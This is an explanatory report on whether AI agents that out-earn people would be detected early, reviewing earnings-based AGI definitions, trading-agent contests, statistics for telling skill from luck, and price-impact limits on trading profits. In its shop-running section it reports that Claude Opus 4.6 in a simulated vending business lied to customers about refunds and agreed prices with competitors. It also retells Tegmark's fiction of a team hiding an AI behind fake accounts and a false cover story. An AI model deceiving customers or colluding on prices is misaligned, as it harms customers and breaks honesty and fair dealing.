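# Whether AI systems that out-earn people would be noticed early, and how long their developer could stay ahead

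## What it means for an AI system to out-earn people, and who would notice

An AI system out-earns people when it makes more money than they do at the same activity with comparable resources. The most likely candidates are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can take actions such as placing orders or paying suppliers. If such a system appeared, it would matter to everyone else how soon they found out and how long its owner could stay ahead.

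One view is that an AI system that out-earns people would be noticed almost at once, because large profits attract attention and then imitators, who shrink the advantage as they catch up. The management scholar Ethan Mollick has made the opposing argument, that the owner would keep the system secret and grow rich. The two views differ partly because the terms are vague. "Earning" covers several activities that leave different traces, "better than people" can mean better than an amateur or better than a large bank, and "noticed" leaves open who notices, since one group may know a year before another has any reason to suspect.

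### Four ways to earn

A trading system makes money by buying an asset for less, or selling it for more, than it turns out to be worth. The usual measure of trading skill is alpha, the return beyond what a stated benchmark or risk model explains. If a fund returns 12 per cent in a year and its benchmark accounts for 9, its alpha is 3 percentage points. The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so beating the market consistently is very hard. To the extent that the hypothesis is true, a trading system has to know or infer something that prices do not yet reflect.

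Running a business takes other abilities. An agent that runs a shop has to choose products, find suppliers, answer complaints and manage cash for months, and one bad decision about a contract can wipe out the gains from many good ones. Paid work is easier in these respects, because the client specifies the task and judges the result, and the worker needs almost no capital. But the agent can't earn more than clients will spend on the tasks it can do.

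The developer can also sell the system as a service and let customers find uses for it. This revenue is evidence of demand, but it is weak evidence that the system can make money on its own. A company can grow rich selling spreadsheet software, even though a spreadsheet can't find customers by itself. An excellent trading system might bring in no service revenue, because its owner would never offer it for sale.

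An AI system's success at short tasks does not carry over to running a firm. Predicting a share price a minute before everyone else does not help it deal with a late supplier, and an observer can infer little from a record of well-executed short tasks about how well it would manage a firm for a year.

The physicist Max Tegmark worked through the same choices in the story that opens his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, reprinted with notes in *AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023). A secretive team builds a powerful AI system and starts with paid work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each dollar spent on rented computing brings in more than two dollars in fees, and the team doubles its money every eight hours until it nears the limit of available tasks, at about $1 million a day. It then considers the stock market but decides against it, because the returns would be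 lower than from selling its own products and the most lucrative trades, based on hacked information, might draw attention. Video games look more promising, but the team fears that the AI could escape through software running on customers' machines, so it chooses to start a media company. The story is fiction and is not evidence about real earnings, but its four options differ in how much they can yield, how fast, and how visibly, and any real owner would face some version of those differences.

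### Better than whom, and after what costs

A person who buys an index fund gets the market's return, less a small fee, without any skill. A system could beat the average amateur stock-picker this way and have no alpha. Beating the best professional is a much stronger claim, and beating the best firm is stronger still, because a firm combines many people's skills with capital, licences, reputation and long-standing contracts.

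An interview in March 2026 illustrates this difference. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fridman proposed this as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI as capable as people in all areas. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that Huang thought AI could already do this, and that he pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. Later in the same conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". The two answers are compatible, because briefly reaching a value of $1 billion is far easier than matching the best firm in an industry. A valuation is also only what investors would pay for a company, which may not have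 earned anything yet.

Whether an AI system out-earns people also depends on whether its costs are counted. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. According to Kahn, it reportedly told investors that it took in $13 billion of revenue in 2025, and it still burned through $8 billion in cash. A single agent can also spend more than it earns. If it earns $50 for a task and uses $60 of computing, it out-earns a person who charges $40 before costs are counted, but it loses $10. Even an agent that makes a healthy profit on every task may never earn back what its developer spent on training it.

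### Who could recognise it, and from what evidence

Recognition here means the point at which a group has good reason to believe, and not merely suspect, that a system out-earns people. Four groups would reach that point in different ways.

Insiders have the accounts, the computing bills and the logs of what the system did. Only they can run the system again from the same starting point to see whether the profit recurs. If the developer has not released the model, insiders may be the only people who know it exists.

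Rivals see products, prices, published test results, the customers they lose and the staff who change employers. They can learn more about a system when its developer sells access, because they can buy access and test the system the same day. If the developer only uses the system to trade, they have to guess from indirect signs.

The people and firms on the other side of the system's trades see the orders and how prices move afterwards. A dealer that keeps losing to the same stream of orders can infer that whoever is behind them is better informed. But the dealer cannot easily tell whether the orders come from a new kind of AI system, an ordinary algorithm or a person with a tip. On an anonymous exchange, it may not even know that they have a single source.

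The public depends on what companies disclose, what reporters dig up, and what eventually appears in prices and official statistics.

In Tegmark's story, Amazon has evidence of the scheme but doesn't put it together. Amazon rents the team its computers and also runs the marketplace that pays it, so one company has records of both the spending and the income. It suspects nothing, because the team has set up thousands of accounts in the names of fictitious people, and the clients see only acceptable transcriptions. The media company is much harder to miss. Its revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day within three, and outsiders begin to speculate that strong AI is behind it. The owners respond by hiring spokespeople and giving a false account of where the films come from. By then the public has long since noticed the money but still lacks good reason to credit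 an AI system with it. The plot requires this cover story to work, so it doesn't show how well one would hold up in reality.

The public could also be slow to notice such a system even if nobody concealed it, because a technology can take time to spread across firms, sectors and countries. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even a system that met an agreed threshold of general ability would need many complementary innovations before industries could use it productively, so the arrival of AGI would not be an obvious event. This is plausible for output and employment across an economy, but it applies less to trading, where a capable system needs little beyond capital and market access to start earning.

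### Ahead in time, in capability or in profit

"Lead" here means the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. People also use the word for a gap in ability or in profit, and a developer can have a large lead in one of these senses and a small one in another.

Suppose that in January developer A's agent attempts 100 freelance jobs and clients accept 80 of them. Developer B's agent attempts the same jobs and clients accept 60. B's agent reaches 80 in July, so A's lead is six months, and the gap in capability in January is 20 jobs. If each accepted job pays $10, A takes in $800 and B takes in $600. If computing costs A $600 and B $450, A makes a profit of $200 and B makes $150, a gap of $50. But if A's computing costs $700 for the same jobs, its profit falls to $100, which is less than B's even though A is still six months and 20 jobs ahead.

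An outsider who looked only at profits would pick the wrong leader in that last case. Profits can also make the leader look further ahead than it is, because where customers buy only from the best supplier, a slight edge in capability can bring in nearly all the profit.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, may be slow or fast. In the example, the number of accepted jobs rises from 60 to 80 in six months. In a fast takeoff, the same six months might take AI from the level of a competent freelancer to a level no person or firm could match. This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that whoever holds a large enough lead could dominate the world.

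### Attempts to define advanced AI by its earnings

Several companies and individuals have tried to define advanced AI by how much it can earn. Their definitions are the closest thing to an agreed signal that a system out-earns people, but each would miss important cases.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to adjudicate claims about AGI, grants that a definition of this type ties an abstract debate to something society can measure and cares about. But the paper also finds that the Charter doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, or at what cost and speed the work must be done. The omission of cost is a serious gap when the question is earnings, because a system could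 meet the definition by outperforming people at most jobs while costing more than their wages. A system that was unbeatable at trading but poor at everything else would make a fortune without meeting the definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) repeats a different objection, that the phrase "economically valuable" treats other kinds of work as worth less.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a more concrete variant from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. An agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI system. Mann calls AI transformative once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This threshold makes "most" precise, but the test still covers only paid work, and an employer's decision to hire doesn't account for what the agent costs to run.

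Microsoft and OpenAI needed a firmer definition of AGI because their contract depended on it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI. In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that an agreement from the previous year defined AGI as systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The figure therefore came from the investors' terms, not from an estimate of what a general intelligence would earn.

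Reports of the clause differ on whether AI systems had to earn the money or only be able to earn it. The version Willison quotes refers to an ability. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes systems that outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. If actual profits count, the signal comes very late, since a secret trading system that made a profit of $5 billion a year would take twenty years to reach $100 billion. If ability is enough, someone has to judge it in advance, and OpenAI, which held most of the evidence, also stood to gain from a positive judgment. On either reading, a company could meet the profit threshold by selling an unremarkable product to enough people.

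In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. The announcement did not include a profit figure. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took the phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. The newspaper quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying that the company had given up exclusivity in exchange for certainty and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

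Two companies with better access to the evidence than almost anyone else left the decision to outsiders and, six months later, stopped making money depend on it. They had other motives in the negotiation, including OpenAI's wish to sell through more cloud providers. Still, the episode gives little reason to expect that even well-placed parties would agree on when such a system had arrived.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a much smaller test in 2023, in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The system must devise an original product, draw up an e-commerce plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). Suleyman expected a system to pass within two years, by mid-2025. In January 2026 he was still calling the test the next big milestone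 and had added that the money must be made legally, according to a short news item by Agarwal, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews this test as one of nine definitions of AGI. According to The Decoder's summary, the researchers object that the test is narrower than OpenAI's wording and that focusing exclusively on financial gain could push development in a risky direction. The test has more immediate faults as a measure of whether a system out-earns people. As reported, it does not deduct computing costs, so a system that gained $900,000 by using $2 million of computing would pass. A system that doubled its stake in nine attempts out of ten would fail, although most investors would want to own it. A developer could also start a thousand copies, each with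 its own $100,000, and announce only the one that reached $1 million.

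## What AI agents earn today, and how skill is told from luck

If a developer starts enough trading agents, some will look skilled through luck alone. An agent's record therefore has to be long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, and in trading that often takes years.

### How long a trading record has to be

The calculation starts from the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. All Sharpe ratios here are annual. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how far they typically stray from their average. A fund that beats Treasury bills by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 20 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

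Suppose that returns in different periods are independent of each other. Over T years, the uncertainty in the measured average return (its standard error) is the yearly volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √T

An agent without skill has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring above t = 2, so researchers commonly use 2 as the threshold for taking a result seriously. Reaching that threshold takes (2/Sharpe ratio)² years. To test for alpha, an analyst uses the return above a benchmark instead of above the risk-free rate. The ratio is then called the information ratio, and the arithmetic is the same.

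The threshold of 2 is too low for an agent picked from a large group. Among 1,000 agents without skill, about 23 will pass it by chance, and after one year the luckiest will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2. To keep the chance of any false alarm among them at 5 per cent, each one's chance of passing has to be 1 in 20,000, which requires a threshold of about 3.9.

| True Sharpe ratio | Time to t = 2 (one agent) | Time to t = 3.9 (best of 1,000) |
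|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 15 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 11 months |

A skilled agent may need longer than these times. One with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 has an even chance of still being below t = 2 after a year, and it needs about two and a quarter years for a five-in-six chance of passing. If a thousand agents run on the same model and buy the same assets, their results are not independent, so the corrected threshold can be somewhat lower than 3.9, which shortens the wait. Outsiders may be unable to make this correction because the developer may never reveal how many agents it started.

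Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested agents built on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI model behind ChatGPT. For records of about a year, the 95 per cent interval around an agent's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, which is the width the formula gives. So an agent with a measured ratio of 1.5 could be excellent or losing money on average.

### Why an insider can know sooner

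An outsider who sees only returns has one number a day to judge the system by, while an insider can compare every forecast it made with what happened, including those it never traded on.

Suppose a system forecasts the next day's return on each of 500 stocks, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with the actual returns. For N independent forecasts, the t-statistic of that correlation is about 0.02 × √N, so reaching t = 2 takes 10,000 forecasts. An insider who sees every forecast has that many after 20 trading days. If the system trades on ten of its forecasts each day, and those ten are no better than the rest, an outsider who sees only the resulting returns needs 1,000 trading days, or about four years, to collect the same evidence.

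Twenty days is optimistic, because shares tend to rise and fall together. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) found that treating every trade as independent made margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for this would stretch the insider's 20 days to 125, or about six months. The researchers work for a company that runs trading agents, and their data show how much extra evidence an insider has. When they examined the market every hour, and not only when an agent took a position, one of their samples grew from 916 positions to 104,780 market-hours.

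The developer also knows how many earlier versions failed, so it could have good reason to trust its system months or years before the system's returns would convince a careful outsider.

### Agents trading in live markets

*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) cites the broker Robinhood's report that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for AI agents to trade in by July 2026. The accounts held more than $100 million, or roughly $1,000 each. Robinhood did not report whether they made money, so the figures show only that people are trying agents.

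The best-known public contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 lost between 42 and 59 per cent. On these figures, the six models together turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss, ChatGPT's, at 63 per cent.

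Over 16 days, an agent would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach t = 2. Qwen's 22 per cent gain is therefore very weak evidence of skill, and the other models' losses are weak evidence that they would always lose.

Nof1 then ran a season in which eight models traded US technology shares. Each model received $10,000 for each of four contests, which had different instructions. In one contest, for example, the models were told how their rivals were doing, and in another they were encouraged to borrow heavily. A Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) says that the models together lost about a third of the money in two weeks and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reported an announcement by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, that Grok 4.20 had made money in all four contests and gained 12 per cent on average.

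Grok's result is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If the 32 results were independent, each with a 6-in-32 chance of a profit, one of the eight models would make a profit in all four contests only about once in a hundred seasons. But the contests covered the same two weeks and the same kind of shares, so a model whose trading style suited that fortnight would tend to make a profit in all four. The rankings also changed a lot between seasons. GPT and Gemini lost about half their money or more in the first season, but newer versions of them came second and third in the next.

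The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests, and ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made money in each, while the median model was profitable in only two. With enough entrants, luck would produce a winner in every contest. Newer models have since replaced those used in the two Alpha Arena seasons. In May 2026 Nof1 was preparing a season in which models could search the web, use more data and think for longer. Azhang said that models need a sophisticated system of software and data around them to have a chance, though his company sells such a system.

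*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tracked 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The prices and news were live, but the trades were simulated and the returns excluded trading costs. All 21 models gained between 1.8 and 6.3 per cent trading 15 large US shares. On Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, 17 of the 21 lost money, and the worst lost 58 per cent.

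When every model profits from the same few shares over the same weeks, a rising market is the most likely explanation. GPT-4.1 did best, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.64, but over 50 days that gives a t-statistic of only about 1.2. The best of 21 agents would need about 2.8 to be distinguished from luck. GPT-4.1 also lost 34 per cent on Polymarket, and across all the models, success with shares had almost no correlation with success on Polymarket.

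Yu and colleagues argue that the agents were not guessing at random, because returns on Polymarket fell by about 2 per cent when the researchers delayed the agents' decisions. A two-day delay made almost no difference to returns on shares. The test suggests that fresh information affected the Polymarket bets, but an agent can use such information and still lose to people who use it better. Newer models have since replaced all 21 in the study.

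### What happened when thousands of agents traded

Barton and colleagues have much more data, from two platforms that their own company runs. On one, DX Terminal Pro, users put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults. An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B traded for each vault for 21 days in February and March 2026. It could choose among 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends mostly on attention.

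Only 16.2 per cent of the vaults ended with a profit, and the median vault kept about 49 per cent of its value. Users as a group withdrew 92 per cent of the ether they had deposited, so larger vaults or a few big winners must have done much better than the median. Every swap carried a 2.3 per cent fee. Buying and selling with a whole vault ten times would cost 37 per cent of its value even if prices never moved. The losses show that the agents did not choose trades well enough to overcome those fees, which is a harder test than most traders face.

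The 3,505 vaults are also not independent tests of the model. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour. Some groups of users did much better than others. For example, 41 per cent of the 87 users who set their agents' controls but never used the chat made a profit. That might reflect a better way to direct an agent, but an analyst can divide thousands of vaults in so many ways that some group will always look good.

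The company's later platform, DXAP, let users design agents to trade perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that allow bets with borrowed money. Between 500 and 599 agents had taken part by mid-August 2026, mostly with simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices. From 8 June to 26 July, the agents lost $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after a standard fee. The simulation ignored slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price a trader gets, so it probably understated the losses.

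Over four days in August, 41 per cent of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. The researchers drew that sample from a leaderboard, so it may contain more good traders than a random sample would. Comparisons within the platform are better evidence, and none of the eight trading styles, six prompt templates or nine groups of agents had a reliably positive return. The agents could not predict better than chance whether a price would rise or fall.

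Part of the loss came from how the agents handled their positions. About 43 per cent of positions were up by at least 3 per cent at some point within a day, yet almost half of those closed at a loss. The agents also borrowed as much in volatile markets as in calm ones. A fixed rule for taking profits and cutting losses would have raised the average return per position by 0.39 percentage points, but none of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried would have made the agents profitable.

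A better model might not have helped much either. The researchers replayed 416 recorded situations to three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although one model cost about 25 times as much to run as another. The replay covered seven days of market data, so it doesn't rule out a difference over months.

These negative results are worth taking seriously. The company reported them even though it would benefit from showing that its agents make money, and it retracted three of its own earlier findings, one of which came from a timestamp error. It also compared agents with identical instructions and found that their results differed by about $3,500. An outsider who saw only the better result could easily have mistaken it for an improvement.

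Another way to prevent hindsight is to record an agent's choices before anyone knows the outcome. Zhu and Cai describe a 2026 study by Carlin and colleagues, who collected stock recommendations from LLMs every day. The models favoured large, fast-growing companies that had recently done well and were in the news. After the researchers adjusted for those characteristics, neither holding the recommended shares nor trading them actively earned a statistically significant extra return. The study is preliminary, and it used prompts like those a household investor might write, so it doesn't show what a professional firm could achieve with the same models.

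### Why tests on past prices mislead

Live records take so long to build that developers usually test trading systems on historical prices. This method, called backtesting, can produce years of results in an afternoon. It has an extra flaw for LLMs because the model's training data may include the outcome. If an agent sells airline shares in a backtest of February 2020, the sale could reflect either good reasoning or training data about the pandemic.

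Wang measured this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. The model's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75 per cent of the time. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, and the margin of error included zero. As the earlier example showed, a correlation of 0.02 would be valuable to a real trader, so even a little memory of past price moves could make an agent with no skill look highly skilled.

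The timing of news can cause the same error without any memory. If a company publishes good results at 16:05, after the market closes at 16:00, a poorly designed backtest may match the headline to that day's closing price, so the simulated agent buys before the news is out. Wang tested a simple rule that bought on good company news and sold on bad, and it earned 0.32 per cent a trade when headlines were matched by date. When Wang released each headline at its real time and the rule traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.067 per cent a trade.

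Testing a model only on dates after its training ends keeps it from relying on memory, but leaves little data. With half a year of clean prices, only a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 or higher can be distinguished from luck, and a newer model has usually arrived by the time more data exist. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, instead hid the names of shares and the dates. When their main test model could see real share codes, it described one company as a "defensive blue-chip", although its data contained only prices and trading volumes. When it was given the same numbers with the codes hidden, it made no trades in any of 25 trials.

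A model could recognise a share from its price pattern even when the name is hidden, and Zhu and Cai warn that masking obvious identifiers may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking ten models to identify the disguised shares. Even with five guesses, the best model found the right share about 10 per cent of the time, and no model got both the share and the approximate date right in more than 1.5 per cent of cases. Some memory could still affect the results, but probably not enough to explain large profits.

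### High returns with almost no alpha

Zhu and colleagues used these disguised data to test ten models on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares, from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The index rose 36.9 per cent, and five of the models beat it. Qwen3.6-Plus did best, with a return of 85.3 per cent in its median run.

The researchers then separated each return into three parts. One part came from the market's overall movement, and another came from styles, which are traits common to many shares, such as strong recent gains or high volatility. The remainder, called alpha, came from picking individual shares. Qwen's average return across its runs consisted of 41.8 points from the market, 29.2 from styles and –0.7 from stock-picking. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model with positive stock-picking alpha, at 0.2 points. GPT-5.5 lost 14.9 points from stock-picking, and Kimi-K2.6 lost 77.8.

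Choosing the right style can itself be a skill, but these results are poor evidence of it. All ten models gained from broadly similar styles, and the best of 18 older kinds of machine-learning model earned 86.6 per cent with much less volatility. Qwen beat the index by 48 percentage points, but its information ratio relative to the index was only 0.48. Over about 2.3 years, that gives a t-statistic of 0.7. At the same ratio, it would take about 17 years to reach the usual threshold of 2.

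Wang's experiments on US shares had similar results. Six models made 91 runs through three periods: the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was –2.3 per cent a year. Market and style exposures accounted for 78 per cent of the return in the median run.

A single one-year run could only have revealed an alpha of about 14 per cent or more, so it is unsurprising that individual runs showed no significant results. Wang got stronger evidence by combining all 9,101 purchases and sales and comparing each run's choices with random shares from the same sector on the same day. The average run was at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from chance. The agents did no worse when Wang removed the news or gave them headlines about the wrong companies.

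Both studies are simulations on past data, and neither establishes what the strongest current models could do. Newer versions have replaced several of the models Zhu and colleagues tested, and Wang used small and mid-size models.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found the opposite. It formed monthly portfolios from the answers of four AI services between April 2025 and January 2026. Simple questions produced no significant gain over the market, but when the prompts asked the models to reason step by step, the portfolios beat the market by an average of 3.04 per cent a month, with an average t-statistic of 2.45.

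That result implies a yearly ratio of about 2.7, which would be outstanding if it lasted. But it covers only ten months, and all four services faced the same market. The researchers also tried at least three kinds of prompt on each service, for at least 12 combinations. The best of 12 independent attempts would need a t-statistic of about 2.6 to be statistically significant. The finding deserves a new test with the prompts fixed in advance, but it does not yet outweigh the negative results.

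### Success that would not appear in public

Zhu and Cai reviewed public research up to 31 August 2026 and concluded that it does not show any general type of AI system earning lasting alpha after costs. They require the profit to persist across different market conditions and to hold for a stated amount of capital. Few studies try to meet that standard, and audited records with real money are rare.

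They do find real progress in forecasting and reading text. In one of the stronger studies they cite, an LLM's reading of headlines published after its training helped predict later share prices, especially for smaller companies and bad news. The effect weakened as more people used such models. Hedge funds that use AI also began with an advantage that later shrank, which bears on how competition erodes trading profits.

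The review also stresses that insufficient public evidence is not evidence of failure, because a firm with a profitable system might destroy its advantage by publishing the details. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, likewise predicted in the article carried by ThinkAdvisor that when agents' trading strategies start to work, outsiders will not hear about it for a while.

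So the public record would look much the same whether no such system existed or one firm had one and kept it secret. The evidence counts against the more modest claim that anyone can buy access to a leading model, give it money and simple instructions, and expect it to beat the market. Thousands of agents have traded in roughly this way without showing an edge. Their results are weaker evidence against a specialised system inside a trading firm. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the contest agents would do better at a top hedge fund, with its private research and faster execution.

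### Running shops and doing paid work

Shops and freelance jobs give clearer evidence than trading, because an observer can see why an agent made or lost money. To get such evidence, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built the simulated vending-machine business described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices.

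Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with less money than it started with, and every model had runs that failed. An agent would misread a delivery date, conclude that its stock was missing, and never recover. This risk isn't visible in an average over five runs, and it matters more to an owner with only one shop.

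Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro reached about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Both fell far short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn. Opus 4.6 also lied to customers about refunds and agreed prices with competitors, and a real shop could not count on keeping profits made that way. These models have all since been superseded.

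Real customers were harder to deal with than simulated ones. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Any employee could see these mistakes without a statistical test.

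In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking costs and customers, and weeks with a loss became much rarer. Anthropic credited much of this to the tools and to fixed procedures, such as checking a cost before quoting a price. The agent was still easy to manipulate. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar machine that month, its reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a games console, which left it more than $1,000 in debt. People at Andon Labs still did the physical restocking. These models have also since been superseded.

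The Remote Labor Index (2025), created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. A typical project took a person about 11 hours and cost $200, though the average cost was about $630. Human judges compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

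That figure describes agents that have been superseded, and later ones may do much better. The test has 240 projects, so the margin of error around 2.5 per cent is about two percentage points, and an agent that satisfied clients on even 10 per cent of projects would stand out after a single round. By contrast, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about four years to reach t = 2.

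## Why trading profits shrink with size and imitation

Traders cannot double their money every month for long, because their own large orders move prices against them and competitors find the same opportunities and use them up. If a trading system started with $1 million and did double it every month, it would pass $1 billion after 10 months and $1 trillion after 20. People would soon notice its owner as one of the largest investors in the world.

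### Why a trader who knows more still holds back

Price impact is how far a trader's own orders move the price against them. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) explains why it exists even when nobody knows who is trading. In its model, one insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random, regardless of its value. Market makers set the price and take the other side of the orders, but they see only the total, so they cannot tell the insider's orders from the rest. When there is more buying than selling, the insider may be behind it, so the market makers raise the price in proportion to the excess.

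Suppose a share costs $100, an insider knows it is worth $104, and every 10,000 shares of extra buying raise the price by $1. If the insider buys 40,000 shares, the price rises to $104 and the insider makes no profit. If the insider buys 20,000, the price rises to $102 and the insider gains $2 a share, or $40,000, which is the most this knowledge can earn in one round. In a single round, the insider always trades half the quantity that would fully correct the price, as Kyle (2023) said in a later presentation. With many rounds, the insider spreads out the trades, and the price gradually comes to reflect all of the insider's information.

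The market makers break even on average, so the insider's whole profit comes from the noise traders. If the noise traders trade twice as much, the insider earns twice as much. An AI system's trading profits would be limited in the same way by how much other people were willing to lose, however good its forecasts were.

Trading patiently makes sense for the insider only if nobody else has the same information. In extensions of the model with two or more competing insiders, each trades aggressively for fear that another will trade first. If trading is frequent enough, prices reflect nearly everything the insiders know almost immediately.

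### How much money one market can absorb

In Kyle's model, an order twice as large has twice the price impact. In real markets impact grows more slowly, and traders commonly estimate it with the square-root law:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

The order size counts all the pieces a trader splits an order into, so splitting it up does not avoid the impact. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls the square-root law one of the most robust regularities discovered in the past 30 years. Earlier estimates of the exponent ranged from about 0.5 in Madrid to 0.7 in London, according to *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011).

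*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) provides the best test, using records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Across 2,299 datasets for individual shares, the average exponent was 0.489, and the variation between shares was about what sampling error would produce. The average for 1,293 active traders, measured individually, was 0.493. Traders with very different methods therefore faced much the same law, but these data don't show how a system far better than people at placing orders would fare.

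Now take a share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent and $1 billion of trading a day. Suppose that a system's trades in it gain 0.5 per cent on average before price impact. If Q is the size of its order, then:

expected profit = Q × (0.5% − 2% × √(Q / $1 billion))

A larger order earns the 0.5 per cent edge on more money, but it also raises the cost of every dollar traded. Profit is highest when the order is 4/9 × (edge/volatility)² of daily volume, which here is about 2.8 per cent, or $27.8 million. At that size, price impact takes two-thirds of the edge, and the trade earns about $46,000. Price impact removes all the profit when the order reaches 6.25 per cent of daily volume, or $62.5 million. This is the strategy's capacity, and larger orders lose money.

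The limit on order size also ends the monthly doubling. Starting from $1 million, the owner would have enough money for the most profitable order within five months. After that, making one such trade a day in this market would earn about $11.6 million a year, whether the owner had $30 million or $30 billion. At that rate, earning $1 billion would take about 86 years.

| Average gain before price impact | Most profitable order | Share of daily volume | Profit per trade |
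|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $6.9 million | 0.7% | $5,800 |
| 0.5% | $27.8 million | 2.8% | $46,000 |
| 1% | $111 million | 11.1% | $370,000 |

Doubling the edge raises the profit eightfold, because the order is four times as large and each dollar in it earns twice as much. But the larger order makes up 11 per cent of the day's trading. The system's success is also much easier to detect, unless the owner gives up some profit by trading less. Suppose the price moves by the full edge within a day, and a dealer can pick out the system's orders. The dealer needs about 64 orders to reach a t-statistic of 2 if the edge is 0.5 per cent, and 16 if it is 1 per cent.

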